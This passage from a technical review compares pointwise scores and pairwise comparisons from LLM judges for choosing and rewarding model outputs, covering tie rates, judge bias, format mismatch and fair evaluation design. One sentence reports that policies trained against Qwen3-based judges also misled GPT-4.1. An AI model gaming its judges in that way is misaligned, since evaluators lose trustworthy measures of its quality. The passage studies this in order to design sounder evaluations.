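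The pointwise version had less information for choosing a solution. Five approvals per solution allow only six possible totals, and Guan and Du broke ties at random. The pointwise version also made 40 calls, while the knockout made 70 and processed 3.5 times as many solutions. Guan and Du did not test graded scores or repeated approvals with the same compute as the knockout.

Ties are a serious weakness of pointwise selection. In a programming example from *V1* (2026), a pointwise judge gave 12 of 16 candidates full marks, and the one selected was too slow. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how often ties occur with GPT-5 as the judge on 7,000 pairs of responses to chatbot prompts. GPT-5 could score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values and tied 59.8 per cent of the pairs. When it compared the responses directly,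 it tied 3.9 per cent.

Landesberg reports recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves. Recovery was 21.1 per cent with scores and 61.2 per cent with comparisons. When the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, comparisons picked that response 78.5 per cent of the time, so GPT-5 could often detect differences that its scores did not show.

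The advantage went the other way when the judges had to choose among four responses.

| Judge | Prompts | Scores, recovery (%) | All pairs, recovery (%) | Comparisons with the same tokens as scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8 | 68.6 | 73.2 |

Comparing all pairs took more than twice as many tokens as scoring and gave a worse choice with both judges, but these samples are very small. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8 per cent here but only 21.0 per cent in Landesberg's main test, which also had four candidates and covered 5,000 prompts. Such a large difference suggests that the tests differed in more than the number of prompts, so the reversal is little more than a reason not to assume that success on pairs extends to larger sets.

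### Equal spending and repeated scores

The ArenaRL experiments lacked a cheap pointwise baseline that averages several scores per response. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) tested this baseline against comparisons at equal dollar cost. Two language models each judged 128 of their own solutions per problem, either one at a time, in pairs of similarly rated solutions (the *V1* method), or in random groups of four. In the groups, the judge scored each solution while seeing the other three. One round of group scoring takes 32 calls, compared with 128 for scoring solutions one at a time.

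On mathematics and puzzles, the groups of four beat the better of the other two methods by 2 to 7 points. On programming, all three methods reached about the same peak.

To explain why more calls eventually stop helping, Buvanesh and colleagues divide the judge's errors into two parts. If p is the probability that an incorrect solution scores at least as high as a correct one, then

p = p² + p(1 − p),

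where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. Suppose a judge gets 20 per cent of pairs wrong. If it has a 20 per cent chance of error on every pair, the bias term is 0.04 and the variance 0.16, and averaging repeated scores can remove most of the errors. If it always gets the same fifth of the pairs wrong, the whole 0.20 is bias, and repetition changes nothing.

They estimate that bias makes up 91 to 99 per cent of the error that remains as spending grows. Scoring solutions together produced less bias than scoring them alone, so seeing alternatives corrected some errors that repeated scoring could not. On programming tasks, however, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups. These results suggest that in RL, calling a pointwise judge more often would not fully make up for its lack of a comparison, although the experiment covered only tasks with checkable answers.

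Developers can also combine the formats. In image generation, *Flash-BoN* (2026) found that discarding weak candidates by score and comparing the rest worked better than scores alone. The method fails if the best candidate scores too low to reach the comparison.

### When the test shares the training format

Most of these selection tests used an answer key or a chess engine to determine which choice was right. Essays and travel plans have neither, so a judge must evaluate the final policy, and the format of that evaluation may favour one type of reward. When a policy is trained on comparisons and tested by win rate, as ArenaRL was on travel and research tasks, the test is close to the training signal.

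In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) measured this effect with models that are now very outdated. They sampled five responses from Alpaca-7B to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs. People also rated and compared the responses in 500 pairs.

When the ratings were converted into preferences, they disagreed with the comparisons on 58 per cent of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 59 per cent for people. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The two formats favoured opposite responses on only 9 per cent of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 14 per cent for people.

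Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the disagreement between the two came from the people rather than the format. One person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Counted the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed about 63 per cent of the time, so the format may have added little to the usual disagreement between people.

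In some cases, though, people clearly applied different standards. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words. People comparing two responses preferred a long riddle because the other response was dull. People rating the responses separately gave the riddle a 2 because it didn't follow the instructions, and gave the other response a 4.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Both models scored one response at a time, so only their labels and training loss differed. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on the responses each model picked. The table shows the gain in win rate against an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. Where the evaluators gave ratings, the response with the higher rating won.

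| Policy and evaluator | Evaluation format | Gain with ratings (points) | Gain with comparisons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, people | Comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Best of 64, people | Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuned, GPT-3.5 | Comparisons | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuned, GPT-3.5 | Ratings | 2.1 | 1.1 |

When human evaluators made comparisons, the model trained on comparisons led the model trained on ratings by 5.9 points. It trailed by 0.7 when they gave ratings, but that gap is too small to show that training on ratings is better in that format. Its average lead across the two formats is 2.6 points, so more than half of the 5.9-point lead may come from the match between training and evaluation.

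The training loss does not explain the pattern. In another test, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings to pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss. The model trained on comparisons still did better when GPT-3.5 compared responses (47.3 against 45.0 per cent), and the model trained on ratings did better when GPT-3.5 rated them (46.0 against 42.0). But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so the judge, as well as the format, was the same in training and evaluation.

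### An evaluation fair to both formats

A fair evaluation would test every policy in both formats and report the results separately. One set of judges would score responses one at a time, and another would compare them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. If a policy led in both formats, its lead could not come from a match between the evaluation format and its training reward. Where tasks have checkable answers, accuracy favours neither format.

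The final evaluation should use judges that played no part in training or checkpoint selection. In *Tournament-GRPO*, one pointwise method fell from first to last among the pointwise methods when an unseen judge was used. Even an unseen judge can share the training judge's weaknesses. For example, policies trained with judges based on Qwen3 also misled GPT-4.1. The evaluation therefore needs judges from several developers and people who read the outputs.

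A judge's preference for long answers may differ between formats, so researchers should report the average length of each policy's answers and win rates with and without a length correction. In the *RUBRIC-ARROW* experiments, correcting for length changed which policy came first.

In the final evaluation, some people should directly compare outputs from the policies trained with pointwise and pairwise rewards, and others should rate the same outputs one at a time. Small samples can easily miss a slight preference. If people prefer one policy 55 per cent of the time, detecting that preference with 80 per cent probability at the 5 per cent significance level takes about 780 comparisons, excluding ties.

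None of these checks shows whether the result would hold in another training run. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly what Chang and colleagues found when they reran Pref-GRPO, each format would need about 22 runs for a true difference of 3 points to be twice its standard error. If the standard deviation were 1 point, one run of each would be enough, but researchers cannot know the standard deviation without repeating the training.
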